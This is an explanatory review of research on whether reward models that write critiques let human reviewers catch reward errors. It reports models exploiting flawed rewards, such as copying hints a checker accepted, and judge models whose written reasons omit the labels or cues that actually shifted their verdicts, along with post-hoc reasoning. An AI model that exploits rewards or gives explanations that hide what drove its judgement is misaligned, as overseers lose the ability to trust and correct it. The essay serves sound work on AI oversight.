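# Whether written critiques let human reviewers catch a reward model's errors

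## Reward models that write critiques, and what it means to audit them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks another model's answers so that developers can train that other model on the scores. It stands in for human judgement, which is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models for "best-of-N" selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

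Some reward models write a critique, an assessment of the answer, before they score it. Proponents often say that this lets people check the reward, because they can read why an answer scored badly and object if the reason is poor. Whether this works depends on the reviewers as well as the model.

Checking a reward model matters because training amplifies reward errors, which are verdicts that are wrong by the standard the reward is meant to represent. If a faulty kind of answer scores well, the model being trained learns to give that kind of answer more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale. A language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so a model that copied the hint earned full reward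 for a wrong answer. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, picked up a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors because of a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Developers applied it only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The error was mostly comic, but it was slow to find. Staff noticed the pattern in November 2025 and identified the cause only after the launch of GPT-5.4, by comparing outputs that contained the words with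 outputs that did not, and by then GPT-5.5 had started training.

### From a bare score to a critique

The older design is the scalar reward model. It takes a question x and an answer y and returns one number, r = f(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the layer that outputs words for a small "reward head" that outputs the number. The training data pair a preferred answer y⁺ with a rejected answer y⁻, and training minimises

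−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other. Nothing in this procedure yields a reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, makes the complaint concrete: the reward reads 0.42, when what the developer needs to know is that the model was guessing about obscure entities. (The handbook's own remedy is to log everything the trained model did and read the logs, which requires no critique at all.)

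A critique-then-score reward model first samples a critique c, given x and y, and then computes a score r = f(x, y, c). Because the model samples the critique, a second run on the same answer may give a different critique and a different score.

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept both the word layer and the reward head. They first trained the model to imitate critiques by a much larger model, then replaced those critiques in the training data with the model's own, and then trained the reward head on preference pairs with the critique as an extra input. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, average accuracy rose by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion. Leaving out the replacement step lowered accuracy by 5.60 and 3.03 points respectively,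 which suggests that the reward head's score depends on the critique's text in some way.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without the head. Their model writes a critique, comes to the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes":

r = p("Yes" | x, y, c).

In one of their examples, a school maths problem, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The proposed solution treated $10 as the price of both services together, so it counted $8 for the pair instead of $16 and gave a saving of $42 instead of $34. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999. The critique-writing model identified the faulty step, gave the correct price and scored the solution 0.0015.

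*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a pairwise form, in which the model reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them and ends with the letter A or B. All these designs are meant mainly to make the verdict more accurate. The two 2024 papers measure accuracy and the quality of the answers that the scores select, but not what a human reader gains from the critiques.

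An individual critique can contain mistakes of reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues draw K critiques, 32 by default, and average:

r = (1/K) Σᵢ p("Yes" | x, y, cᵢ).

This is sensible engineering but awkward for an audit, because no single critique explains the mean. In another of the paper's examples, a solution to an algebra problem makes an error while simplifying the equation of a line. The printed critique catches the error and concludes "No", but the averaged score is 0.438, only narrowly a rejection. A reader of that critique alone would expect a score near zero. Many of the other critiques presumably accepted the solution, and a reviewer would have to read those too to understand the reward.

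The accuracy lost by scoring from one critique instead of several depends on the model. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores from up to 16 critiques but gained at most 0.70 points, and only on reasoning questions. Zhang and colleagues saw larger gains, and even two votes beat the single critique their model produces when it always picks the most likely next word.

Training on verdicts alone also doesn't reward a critique for being true. If developers train a pairwise model by reinforcement learning and check only whether its final choice matches the human label, a sound critique and a spurious one earn the same reward whenever they lead to the same choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared two sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both picked the set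 that a human expert had preferred. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, including that the losing adverts ran over the limit and never named the product. o3-mini's reasons matched none of them. It praised the emoji and gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters.

Training by imitation has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping every model-written critique with a correct yes/no verdict lets random guesses through half the time, so they showed the critique-writer a reference solution when generating training data. Wang and colleagues, like *EnGRICH* (2026), go further by including human reasons in the training signal.

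### Why a critique might make errors easier to catch

Here, a judge is any language model that evaluates answers, whether or not its output feeds into training. Its verdict is its decision, which may be a score, a label such as "accurate", or a preference between two answers.

One argument for critiques is that they let developers see why a reward model reached its judgement. Surveys treat this as true almost by definition. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists interpretability as an advantage of critiques because they can include explanations for the score, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) rates critique-based models above "black-box" scorers because they expose the rationale behind each judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds that writing a critique forces the model to identify which qualities matter for the question,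 for instance that the logic of code matters more than its comments.

If the Nerdy reward had come with critiques that praised the creature metaphors, a developer who read a few dozen might have spotted the problem months earlier. But this would have worked only if the critiques mentioned the creatures. The surveys assume that the written rationale is the one that determines the score, and that still needs to be shown.

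The other argument is that checking a stated flaw should be easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in code and supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP contains problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a long time. The usual hypothesis is that NP is the larger class. In the analogy, the human is the quick but limited checker and the model is the solver. A person who only has to recognise a valid critique could then supervise work they could not evaluate alone.

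One of their synthetic tasks shows how checking a critique can be easier than finding the flaw without it. The answer assigns "true" or "false" to nine variables and is supposed to satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Each clause has three parts, at least one of which must hold. The critique names a clause that fails. A reviewer can check it by looking up three values, but without the critique would have to work through the clauses until they found one that fails.

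Saunders and colleagues do not think the asymmetry always holds. A proposal for dealing with climate change may raise hard economic questions, which may depend on climate forecasts, so a critique of the proposal may be no easier to judge than the proposal itself.

The analogy also implies a limit on what critiques can reveal. Naming a flaw is a short proof that an answer is bad, but there is no equally short proof that an answer is good. When a judge scores a sound answer too low, its critique will normally cite a hallucinated flaw, and a reviewer can check the answer and see that the flaw isn't there. But when a judge scores a faulty answer too high, its critique may omit the fault, and the reviewer has to find it unaided. Unfortunately, overscored answers are the ones that training makes more common, as with the copied hints and the goblins.

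The argument still has some use in such cases. A critique may give a visibly bad reason for praising an answer, and a step-by-step critique, like those Zhang and colleagues train models to write, at least lists the steps the model accepted. But checking every listed step is nearly the same as marking the answer from scratch.

### Checking the answer and checking the judge

A reviewer, meaning the person who checks an answer or a verdict, can put the same critique to two uses that are easily confused.

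The reviewer may want to know what is wrong with the answer. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to read a summary and list as many of its flaws as possible, in some conditions with model-written critiques available. In this task a critique serves as a tip, and a bad one wastes time but can be discarded. The researchers observe that their model can help without always producing valid critiques.

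The reviewer may instead want to audit the reward, which means checking whether the judge got it wrong. The cases that matter are then only those where the judge is mistaken, and in those cases the critique comes from the system being audited and usually supports the mistake. Success in finding flaws is therefore only indirect evidence about success in auditing.

The two tasks also call for different measures. Overall accuracy says little about an audit: if a judge is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who agrees with everything is 95% accurate and catches no errors at all. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, split the figure in two. Let A be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let H be the same for the human. Then

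q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0) and q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1).

q₀ is the share of the judge's errors on which the reviewer reaches the right answer, and 1 − q₁ is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer would get wrong. A reward is auditable when reviewers catch enough of its errors to justify the cost of review (high q₀) and overturn few correct verdicts (low 1 − q₁). Both shares are simple counts when the judge gives labels, but with numerical rewards somebody must first decide how far off a score has to be to count as an error.

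Reviewers' overall accuracy can rise with a model's help even as their accuracy on the items the model gets wrong falls. In one condition tested by Shi and colleagues, a Gemini model divided each task into parts and filled in many of the answers for people to review. Across 3,957 items, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. On the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, panel accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues treat this comparison as observational, and pre-filled subtasks are a different kind of help from a critique attached to a score, so the size of the drop should not be assumed to hold for reward auditing. But in reward auditing too, a higher average can hide worse performance on the items the model gets wrong.

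### What has to hold for the claim to be true

The claim that critiques make a reward auditable assumes that the critiques are faithful and correct, and that reviewers can act on them.

A faithful critique states the considerations that actually produced the verdict. In the streaming subscriptions example, suppose the critique cites the overlooked "each" but the score fell because the solution was short. The reviewer would confirm the error, approve the verdict and learn nothing about the bias, which will also penalise the next short solution that is correct. Saunders and colleagues suggest a realistic way this could happen: a model may recognise a writer's style and infer that this writer tends to make mistakes, without identifying the mistake. On their summarisation task, models were indeed better at picking out flawed summaries than at stating the flaws.

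A critique is correct if its claims about the answer are true, whether or not they produced the verdict. Correctness is nearly all that matters to someone looking for flaws in an answer. An auditor can also use a critique that is faithful but false, because it can expose a reward error if the reviewer notices the falsehood. But when a judge often reports hallucinated flaws, the audit depends entirely on the reviewer noticing them, and when a judge skips real flaws, its critique gives the reviewer nothing to notice.

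Finally, the reviewer needs the time and knowledge to check what the critique says, and enough independence to overrule it. Most people can work out the price of two subscriptions, but far fewer can check a claim about tax law or the behaviour of an obscure software library. If such a claim is fluently written, it may lead a reviewer to drop a justified doubt.

This link can fail through over-reliance or under-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defined both terms for a study in which people checked facts with an AI assistant, and the definitions apply directly to reviewers and judges. Reviewers over-rely on the judge when, on cases it gets wrong, they do worse with its help than without it. They under-rely on it when they still get a case wrong that the judge got right.

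In a hypothetical example, a judge labels 100 sentences "accurate" or "inaccurate" and gets 80 right. One group of reviewers labels the same sentences without seeing the judge's output, and a comparable group labels them after reading its verdicts and critiques.

| | Reviewers right without help | Reviewers right with help |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sentences the judge got right | 60 | 76 |
| 20 sentences the judge got wrong | 12 | 7 |
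| All 100 sentences | 72 | 83 |

Over-reliance is the fall from 12 to 7 in the number of the judge's errors that reviewers caught. Under-reliance is the 4 sentences that reviewers with help still got wrong, out of the 80 on which the judge was right. Under-reliance is a plain error rate, but over-reliance has to be measured against unaided reviewers, because they missed 8 of the judge's 20 errors without seeing any critiques. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the critiques had worked, although reviewers now catch five fewer of the judge's errors.

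Jain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this way of counting, which sorts cases by the judge's final verdict. A judge that gathers sound evidence but reaches the wrong verdict counts as wrong, even if the evidence led the reviewer to the right answer.

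## Whether the critique states what moved the score

A reviewer who reads an unfaithful critique is checking reasons that did not produce the score. It is hard to find the cause of a verdict by inspecting a neural network directly, so researchers mostly test faithfulness by changing something that should not matter, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's stated reasons mention it.

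### Planting an irrelevant cue

In the usual version of this test, researchers keep a question and two answers fixed and label each answer, for example by dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swap the labels. Nothing else differs, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the labels. The verdict shift rate measures how much the verdicts change, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label.

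Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labeling one story human-written and the other machine-written, compared with the reverse, shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. The judges never acknowledged the labels in their explanations, which cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

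The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but computes it as the difference between two selection rates. If a fraction a of verdicts flips towards the favoured label and a fraction b flips away from it, the share that flips is a + b, but the paper reports a − b. The judges may therefore have flipped more often than the figures suggest, but not less. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is also a net change of only four verdicts, so the small shifts are weak evidence. A date can also be relevant. A 1950 explanation of how antibiotics work is probably out of date, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for that, but the judge's reasons should then mention the date.

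Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results for date and education on the LitBench stories. Shifts are in percentage points, towards the story labelled as new or as written by an educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: reasons that mention it | Education: shift | Education: reasons that mention it |
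|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The title overstates the case a little, because two of the judges did mention some of the labels on the factual ELI5 questions. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, and they mentioned education in 58% and 76%. The date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, although the ethnicity label moved its verdicts by only 3 points. So whether a reason mentions a label doesn't show whether the label influenced the verdict.

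An auditor who reads ten critiques will notice the date if 57% of them mention it, but if none do, reading more will not help. How often the same judge mentions the date can depend on the material. Gemma's critiques mentioned it 46% of the time on factual answers and never on stories, although the shift in scores was nearly as large on stories.

The acknowledgment rate also covers all verdicts, including those the label did not change. An honest judge would therefore score well below 100%, and we cannot tell from a rate of 57% whether the judge mentioned the label when its verdict flipped.

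A more serious limitation is that both studies prompted the judge to give its choice before its reason. The reason therefore justifies a choice the judge has already made, whereas a critique-then-score reward model writes its critique before the score.

The judges in both studies are also old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote a short explanation ending in a verdict. They also corrected for chance by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the verdict changes that repetition alone produced. The order of the answers hardly affected the newer judges' verdicts. These judges were less biased than typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, although the same prompts tended to bias both kinds. The large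 shifts in the table are therefore a poor guide to current judges. But the study measured only verdicts, so it does not show whether newer judges' explanations mention the cues that still affect their verdicts.

### The same verdict with different reasons

A label can change the critique without changing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

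- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels that name each summary's source, either a language model or an older extraction program.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the correct ones.

In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so the "true" labels were arbitrary. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. But with a plain prompt, the judges never declared a tie in 1,000 comparisons, although the prompt allowed it, and they gave reasons for their preference every time.

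Without labels, the judges split roughly evenly. Under Truth, three of the five chose the summary labelled as a language model's in all 1,000 comparisons, and the other two chose it in 860 and 750. Under Flip, they still mostly chose the same summary, even though its label now named the extraction program. The labels changed the verdicts, but the effect is hard to interpret because a simple preference for one label cannot explain it. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not prevent this. Under that prompt, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 97 times without labels and 680 times with the "true" ones.

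To measure changes in the reasons, Tapwal and colleagues took the comparisons whose verdict was the same under Blind and Flip. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

δ(e, e′) = (1 − cos(e, e′)) / 2,

where e and e′ are the embeddings of the explanations with and without labels. A value of 0 means the two embeddings point the same way, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The average over these comparisons is the explanation drift.

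The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all the judges is hard to believe. By the formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions while defending the same verdict on the same texts. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or made its tone more confident, the same measure gave only 0.13 to 0.18 with the plain prompt. The higher figures may come from another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In any case, almost any change to a prompt will alter the wording of the reply, so drift alone is weak evidence that the judges rewrote their reasons to suit the labels.

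A second, more informative measure compares each explanation's embedding with descriptions of the two labels and counts how often the explanation leans towards the favoured one. When the verdict was unchanged, this happened in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in no more than about 10% for the other three. In the padding test, 30% to 55% of explanations under the plain prompt fitted the planted cue. A judge may reward length while its explanation cites "detail". A count of explicit mentions would miss this, and so would most reviewers, since "more detailed" is an ordinary reason to prefer a summary.

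The paper tested only small models on one task and gives no confidence intervals. The label effects nearly disappeared when the judge had to commit to its quoted evidence before stating a preference, but it then called more than 80% of the pairs ties.

### Flaws the model detects but does not write down

Cue tests look for an influence that the critique leaves out. A critique can also leave out a flaw that the model is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this, which compares three abilities of one model by the quality of the answers they yield:

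- Generator (G): the model writes one answer.
- Discriminator (D): the model writes two answers, and its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw decides which to keep.
- Critique (C): the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins.

If D beats C, the model's flaw detector holds information that its critiques don't convey. The comparison gives critiques some advantage, because in C a person discards the invalid ones, which adds some human judgement to the model's.

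D beat C on summaries and on the logical formulas. C beat D on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. Across five models of increasing capability, the gap on summaries stayed roughly constant. It may have narrowed on most of the synthetic tasks, but the trend on RACE was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues found no clear evidence that critiques catch up with detection as models improve.

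This result warrants some caution. The models date from 2022 and learned to critique by imitating people, so they were unlikely to write a criticism that no person would have written. For summaries, quality was measured by human ratings, and the same study found that people miss flaws. But the gap matters for auditing, because a problem can lower a reward that draws on the flaw detector without appearing in the critique.

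In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, on judge models' internal activations to predict which of two answers people had preferred. They used LLMBar, a benchmark on which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched the human label 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The probe reached 84.6% on the same judges. Length accounts for much of that accuracy, since always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels.

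The probe beat the raw verdicts by an average of 12 points over eight benchmarks, but by only 7 when the judge's results were averaged over both answer orders. It had no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared activations with verdicts and did not examine critiques. They also note that information a probe can decode is not necessarily information the judge used. Even a perfectly faithful critique would leave out information the judge did not use, because it did not affect the verdict. Some judges may therefore contain unused information that would help a reviewer overturn a wrong verdict.

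### Whether the score follows the critique

An obvious objection to the cue tests is that a critique-then-score model's score depends on its critique, so the critique cannot be an afterthought. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, for example, describes the preference label as derived from the critique.

Despite the name, the critique does not always come before the score. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a common way to score with a model of this kind is to use the probability that the first word of its critique is "Correct" or "Incorrect". The rest of the critique cannot have influenced a score taken at that point. Yet the textbook, like the surveys mentioned earlier, recommends using the critique to diagnose verdicts.

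A model's verdict may also be fixed before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this happens in general language models. A probe could predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model began reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match, sometimes with invented premises and sometimes with a conclusion that did not follow.

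Reward models can evidently judge a good deal without a critique. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to give its preference either as its very first word or after written reasoning. With 8 billion parameters it averaged 77.6% on three benchmarks without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Reasoning therefore changed some verdicts, at least 6.6% of them on balance. For many of the rest the critique may only have confirmed a choice that the model would have made anyway. (The paper's recommended version skips the reasoning when the first-word verdict looks confident, which leaves a reviewer with nothing to read in exactly those cases.)

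A direct test would keep the question x and the answer y, replace the critique c with a different critique c′, and check whether the score f(x, y, c′) changes to match the new critique. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a trained reward model's written critiques. The closest is an experiment in *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) on a reward model that produces a sequence of vectors instead of a written critique. The model reads two answers and a rubric (a list of criteria), generates the vectors, and then picks an answer.

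For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer. This raised the log-odds of choosing that answer by 4.58 on average, multiplying the odds by about 98. They then restored the original rubric but replayed the vectors the model had produced under the altered one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, multiplying the odds by about 16. The verdict therefore depends partly on the intermediate assessment in these vectors, which accounted for about 60% of the shift on the log scale. The altered rubric also moved the model's preference directly, before the model had produced any vectors. It is unknown whether a written critique carries more or less of the effect than these vectors do.

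An experiment on question answering, rather than judging, suggests that whether a critique states what moved the score could vary a lot with its format. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash answer questions using retrieved text that could conflict with what the model had learned in training. The researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that there was no conflict and that it would trust the text. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but from 78.1% to 28.0% with a structured protocol. The paper acknowledges that the inserted sentence works partly as an instruction, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure reliance on the reasoning's content. Still, the small drop under ordinary reasoning shows that a model's answer can depend little on the reasons it wrote first.

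*Judging the Justification* (2026) reports that trained reward models can write rationales that end in a verdict inconsistent with the assessments in the same rationale. A reviewer can at least spot this inconsistency, which is a sign that the critique does not state what moved the score.

### Why dependence does not make the critique complete

Even if a swapping test showed that the score always followed the critique, there are two ways the critique could still leave out what moved the score.

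The first is the answer's direct effect on the score, which does not pass through the critique. In the streaming subscriptions example, the reward model could lower the score for brevity as well as for the real error, and swapping critiques would not reveal the brevity penalty.

The second would remain even if developers closed that route and computed the score from the critique alone. An irrelevant feature z can influence what the model writes. The model samples its critique from p(c | x, y, z), so a change in z changes which critiques are likely, and through them the score, even if no critique mentions z. For example, a judge might read two answers with the same small arithmetic slip, one terse and the other long and friendly. It points out the slip in the terse answer and gives it 4 out of 10, but writes that the friendly answer's method is sound and gives it 8. Both critiques are correct,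 and each score follows from its critique. A reviewer who reads only the terse answer's critique would confirm the slip and approve the score. The bias shows up only when someone compares how strictly the judge treated similar answers.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in models trained to imitate the reasoning model R1. Their written reasoning changes their answers but does not include the real reasons for them. It is still useful for a score to depend on the critique, because an auditor can learn nothing about the score from a critique that doesn't affect it. But this dependence doesn't rule out an influence that the critique never mentions.

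### From prompted judges to trained reward models

Nearly all the cue evidence comes from general-purpose models that researchers prompted to act as judges. Training a reward model could make its critiques more or less faithful. The same survey reports that when developers reward a model for how its whole reasoning reads, the model shifts toward unfaithful responses. Training on outcomes alone gets models to mention planted cues more often. Training a reward model to produce convincing critiques could plausibly make those critiques less faithful too, but the finding concerns models that answer questions, and nobody seems to have tested it on reward models.

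The cues in these tests also differ from those in ordinary use. A reward model is not normally given a note saying that an answer dates from 1950, and the order of answers cannot affect a model that scores them separately. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their comparison partly because five of their nine kinds of test do not apply to such a model. The features that distort real rewards are mostly in the answer itself, such as length, a confident tone or frequent mentions of goblins. These are harder to vary on their own, because padding an answer or changing its tone may also change its quality. The padding and tone tests by Tapwal and colleagues come closest to the problem an auditor faces, but in those tests the critique could also describe the bias as a virtue.

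## Whether the critique names the answer's real flaws

A critique can state exactly what determined the score and still be wrong about the answer. It may report a flaw that isn't there, or focus on a trivial flaw and miss the important one. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and the same judge can look careful or careless depending on the measure.

### Asking people to rate critiques

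The simplest method is to ask readers to rate how helpful a critique is, but a single rating mixes several qualities. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, imagine two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other says nothing false but raises only two quibbles. It isn't obvious which deserves the higher rating.

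These OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. It gives no scores, so it is not itself a reward model. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique's overall quality relative to the others, and also answered narrower questions:

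- Bug inclusion: did the critique point out a particular bug that the researchers already knew about?
- Comprehensiveness: did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Nitpicks: did it raise at least one trivial complaint?
- Hallucinated flaws: did it report at least one problem that the code does not have?

On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by human contractors 63% of the time. This is weak evidence that the critiques were right. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects such preferences, that contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim, and that they may not notice when a critique leaves out an important problem. Critiques are supposed to make up for these same weaknesses. Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially when nobody had pointed out a specific bug to them.

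Reviewers agreed most on bug inclusion, where they only had to check whether the critique mentioned a bug they already knew about. Earlier raters had caught some of these bugs in ChatGPT's answers. To get harder ones, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

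Bug inclusion does not measure whether a critique catches the answer's other flaws, and the result depends on which bugs the researchers choose. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. Before the researchers added the search procedure described below, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's on naturally occurring bugs.

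Both test sets also contained only code with known bugs, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would invent a flaw in sound code. An auditor needs to know that rate when a judge has scored a good answer too low. A well-rated critique also doesn't necessarily help a reader reach the right verdict. In a separate test, critiques from an early version did not significantly help contractors pick which of two programs worked.

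### Catching more and inventing more

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. In one of the paper's examples, a function was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code only checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check, which is a real security hole. But it also warned that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although the task didn't require writing to files.

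Precision is the share of a critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it mentions. McAleese and colleagues tuned the balance between them with a search procedure. It forces CriticGPT to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four versions. A reward model that had learned to predict contractors' ratings of critiques scores them. The procedure keeps the best two and forces each to add another comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

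r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of highlighted passages, and λ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.7. With λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1, but with λ = 0.2 the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. In practice the settings gave critiques with between two and five highlighted passages on average.

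The researchers do not know which setting is best for producing training data, because collecting a separate set of human ratings at each setting was too expensive. The best setting for an audit may be different, because judging whether a low score is fair requires checking each cited flaw that could justify it.

If the contractors could not tell that a claim in a critique was false, the reward model was not trained to penalise it, so the search may also favour critiques whose errors are hard to see. CriticGPT hallucinated fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than the human contractors did, and McAleese and colleagues call the remaining rate "still quite high".

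### Comparing critiques with human reasons

Most answers do not come with a known bug, so more recent studies compare a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for their own verdicts. Wang and colleagues call their measure "rationale consistency." They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written comments, and had GPT-5 split the comments into single points. GPT-5 kept only concrete problems, merged duplicates, and dropped points on which the experts contradicted each other. This left three to seven points per pair, with an average of 4.4.

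The judge then lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. Another language model compares every human point i with every reason j and assigns a score sᵢⱼ from 0, for no match, to 1, for a full match. A reason that only calls an answer illogical, without indicating where, gets 0. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so that a single broad complaint cannot earn credit for several. If π is a set of such one-to-one matches, the best total for a pair of answers is

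S = max over π of Σ sᵢⱼ,

and rationale consistency is the average, over all N pairs, of that total divided by the number of human points:

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Hₖ|.

In the earlier example of the adverts for Tips, o3 scored 3/4, missing only the expert's complaint about hashtags. Its critique mentioned that the adverts it preferred left out the idea of playing in advance. o3-mini scored 0/4.

A score of zero means that o3-mini missed what the expert cared about, but its reasons can still be true. The winning adverts did have a heading about the character limit, and they did label each option clearly. The expert's reasons are also open to question. The user had asked only for a "count limit 100", and the expert's complaint that the losing adverts were too long assumes that this meant characters rather than words.

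The formula measures recall and does not penalize false claims. A judge that matches three human points and invents two flaws gets the same score as one that matches three points and adds two true observations.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, all from about 2025, and the best scored only around 0.4. o3-mini scored nearly 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Changing the model that did the matching made almost no difference.

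A score of 0.4 doesn't show that most of what these judges write is wrong. The human list can pool the comments of three experts, so any one of them might also score well below 1. Until somebody measures how well experts match each other, it is hard to say how far 0.4 is from a good human critic's score. The limit of five reasons also makes a perfect score impossible on the longest lists.

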